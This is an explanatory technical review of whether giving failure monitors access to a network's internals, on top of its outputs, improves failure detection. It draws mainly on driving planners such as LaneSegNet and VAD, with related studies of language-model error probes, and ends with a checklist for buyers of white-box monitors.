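For LaneSegNet, adding the internals changed AUROC by −0.014, with a 95% interval from −0.035 to +0.008. Over five training runs with different random starts, the change was +0.006 (−0.016 to +0.027). Combining the final scores of the two monitors changed AUROC by +0.007 (−0.002 to +0.015). A large gain is therefore unlikely, but a small one is possible. Combining the scores had little practical benefit. After the riskiest 40% of frames were rejected, the failure rate among the rest was 23.5% with the output monitor and 22.9% with the combined scores.

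For VAD, adding the internals lowered AUROC by 0.007 on the 2-metre label. Advani and colleagues report no statistically clear improvement on any label where they tested the addition. However, they show the intervals for VAD only as error bars on a chart of average precision.

An ideal classifier could ignore the internals, so the lower combined score must come from imperfect training or chance. VAD computes its path from its internals, so the internal monitor's lower AUROC probably means that the relevant information is harder for a small classifier to extract from 512 numbers than from 24.

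The choice of baseline made a large difference, and one that left out either the planned path or the vehicle's state would have made the internals look necessary. For a slightly broader VAD label, which also counted collisions, the internals reached an AUROC of 0.844. This was higher than the path and command (0.815) or the state and command (0.753), but the path, state and command together reached 0.900.

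The density scores were much weaker. The best one reached 0.729 on LaneSegNet, while those on VAD's image and road features were close to chance, at 0.500 and 0.526.

### When the label uses the path the monitor sees

VAD's 2-metre label is based on the distance between its planned path and the path the human driver took. The output monitor has to predict failures without the human's path, but it receives the planned path, which may reveal a lot. At high speed, for example, a small percentage difference in speed becomes a large distance after three seconds.

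The output monitor's advantage is fair, because a deployed monitor would also have access to the planned path. But the result might not apply to failures that depend more on the surroundings, such as collisions.

Advani and colleagues therefore tested two labels that depend on information hidden from the output monitor. One marks plans that bring the car within a metre of the real position of a vehicle or pedestrian. The other marks plans that touch the road boundary where the human's path did not.

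The boundary result supports their conclusion, since adding the internals lowered AUROC from 0.818 to 0.802. The evidence on road users is incomplete because the results table gives no combined score. The two separate monitors scored almost the same, at 0.705 and 0.703, but they could have caught different failures, which is why Advani and colleagues recommend testing the combination.

Both labels still depend partly on the planned path, so they reduce the circularity without removing it. LaneSegNet has the same problem, because its label compares the predicted lanes with the real ones and the output monitor also receives the predicted lanes. Advani and colleagues do not repeat the test on LaneSegNet with a label that avoids this.

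Another weakness of the heading label is that heading errors are rare on straight roads and common in turns, so the navigation command alone reached an AUROC of 0.795. On strongly curved paths, all the monitors were close to chance. They had mostly learned to recognise turns, much as TRIM may have learned to recognise crowded scenes.

### How far the result reaches

The audit covers two networks and a limited set of monitors. LaneSegNet's internals were averaged over large areas, which could erase a small but important detail. Its label also does not cover missing or invented lanes. A missing lane leaves no trace of its shape in the output, so internals might be more useful for detecting one.

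All the monitors in the incremental tests learned from labelled failures. An engineer without such labels could still use a density score on the internals. Advani and colleagues did not test whether a density score on the outputs would work as well.

They also did not test gradients or ensembles. Since an ensemble uses additional networks, the audit doesn't contradict ensembles' advantage in the driving simulator.

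Results from an earlier monitor for VAD suggest that the audit's classifiers missed useful information about collisions. In *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained RiskMonitor to predict whether a plan would bring the car within a metre of another road user. One version uses only the internal vectors for the plan and the surrounding road users. On the same set of recorded drives as the audit, it reached an AUROC of 0.851, compared with about 0.70 for the audit's internal monitors. The gap is large, but the figures are not directly comparable because the labels and training methods differ.

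The audit's output monitor was probably also weaker than it could have been, because its 24 numbers leave out VAD's predictions of where other road users will go. When Xiong and colleagues added these predictions, expressed relative to the planned path, to their internal monitor, AUROC rose by 5.7 percentage points (interval 2.9 to 8.3) to 0.907. This shows that outputs can add information to internals, though the audit asked the reverse. The only monitors in the main comparison that use the predicted paths without internals are hand-written rules and statistical formulas, and a trained classifier might do much better.

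RiskMonitor also provides a reason to keep looking at internals. Across four planners, 11% to 21% of the collisions in predicted plans involved an object the planner had not detected. The version that uses internals still ranked these cases above safe ones, with an AUROC of 0.818 to 0.893. The internals may contain traces of the missed object, but the monitor could also be using something visible from outside, such as the car's speed.

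Ensembles did not have a clear advantage in this study. On the planner UniAD, a five-member ensemble combined with a hand-written collision rule scored 0.815, while the internal version of RiskMonitor scored 0.824. On VAD, the ensemble scored only 0.700.

### Studies that do find a gain

A brief search found no direct reply to the audit, but found a similar test on language models with a different result. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) trained a classifier on several kinds of output information, including the text, the prompt, token probabilities and agreement among repeated answers. They then added a single score from a probe on the hidden states.

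One study tested two models on cybersecurity questions. In the recall task, the model had to give the identifier of an attack technique or software weakness, and any answer containing an invented identifier counted as wrong.

| Model and task | Outputs | Hidden states | Combined | Gain, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, recall | 0.989 | 0.944 | 0.991 | 0.002 (0.001 to 0.003) |
| Llama 3.1, recall | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 | 0.004 (0.001 to 0.008) |
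| Qwen2.5, multiple choice | 0.820 | 0.829 | 0.849 | 0.029 (0.019 to 0.039) |
| Llama 3.1, multiple choice | 0.747 | 0.792 | 0.806 | 0.060 (0.045 to 0.075) |

The hidden states added information in all four tests. On recall, they improved on the outputs even though they were worse than the outputs when used alone, but the gain was too small to matter much in practice. The LaneSegNet audit could easily have missed a gain of that size.

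The larger gains depended partly on the baseline omitting some of the model's response. Llama usually explained its multiple-choice answers, but the main baseline included only the text of the chosen option. When Li and colleagues added the full response, the baseline's score rose to 0.769 and the gain from hidden states fell from 0.060 to 0.039. The interval for the smaller gain, 0.026 to 0.052, still excluded zero.

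Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, found smaller gains for image classifiers. Many monitors measure how close an image's activations are to those of a particular class. Softmax confidence already reflects much of this. In one comparison, measuring distance within the predicted class instead of across all classes raised AUROC by 5.6 percentage points when the monitor was used alone, but only by about 0.2 points when it was combined with softmax confidence.

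Their method, CANARY, therefore removes the directions in which the activations vary most and measures distance in the remaining ones. It compares each image with correctly classified training images of the predicted class. After converting this distance and the softmax confidence to percentiles, r and m, it computes

score = w ln m + (1 − w) ln r

where validation images determine the weight w. On altered and unusual images, CANARY raised the average AUROC from 0.854 to 0.855 for one network and from 0.832 to 0.841 for another. The gains were generally largest where softmax confidence was weakest.

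CANARY takes about 50 microseconds per image on a desktop GPU, but its stored training activations occupy about 0.6 GB, far too much for a microcontroller. The baseline was a single confidence score, so the internals might add less to a classifier trained on all the output probabilities.

Other results point in the same direction but use narrower controls. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.81 for a probe and 0.77 to 0.78 for a classifier using eleven features of the written reasoning. Adding the probe's score to those features gave a statistically clear improvement. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), a detector using internals identified failed runs of AI agents with an AUROC of 0.787. This fell to 0.679 after the researchers removed the effect of run length, which can be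 measured without access to internals.

*Structured Representation Probing for Risk Anticipation in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Liang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) reports that a probe on the internals of the driving model VAD predicted collisions and traffic violations in a simulator with an AUROC of 0.853. The best output-based monitor reached 0.810. But the probe learned from labelled failures, while the output monitors used hand-designed scores. The comparison includes no classifier trained on the outputs with the same labels, and no combined monitor, so it doesn't show that the internals were necessary.

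### What a buyer should ask for

For their probe, Liang and colleagues measured an overhead of only 0.2% to 2.7% of the driving network's running time on a data-centre GPU. Access may be the larger obstacle, since a supplier has to keep the exposed activations compatible when it updates the network. A buyer should therefore ask the seller of a white-box monitor for this comparison:

1. Define the failures that should trigger the fallback, including failures whose causes do not appear in the outputs, such as an undetected pedestrian.
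2. Train the best possible monitor on everything visible from outside, including all the outputs, recent history and the vehicle's state.
3. Add the internals and train again with the same labels and the same amount of tuning.
4. Test both monitors on the same new drives. Report the difference with an interval that treats each drive as a unit, because neighbouring frames are not independent.
5. Compare how many failures each catches at the false-alarm rate the product can tolerate, with separate results for conditions such as turns and heavy traffic.
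6. Measure the time and memory of both on the target device.

The new drives should include unfamiliar places or tasks. *ActProbe* (2026) monitors robots through the actions they output. It reports that internal features mix the appearance of a scene with the robot's behaviour, which limits how well a small probe works on new tasks.

The buyer should also decide beforehand how large a gain would justify the access. If the minimum is 0.02 AUROC, the LaneSegNet interval from one training run suggests that the internals are not worth buying, because its upper end is 0.008. The interval from five runs extends to 0.027, so a large enough gain remains possible, and the seller would need to test more drives.
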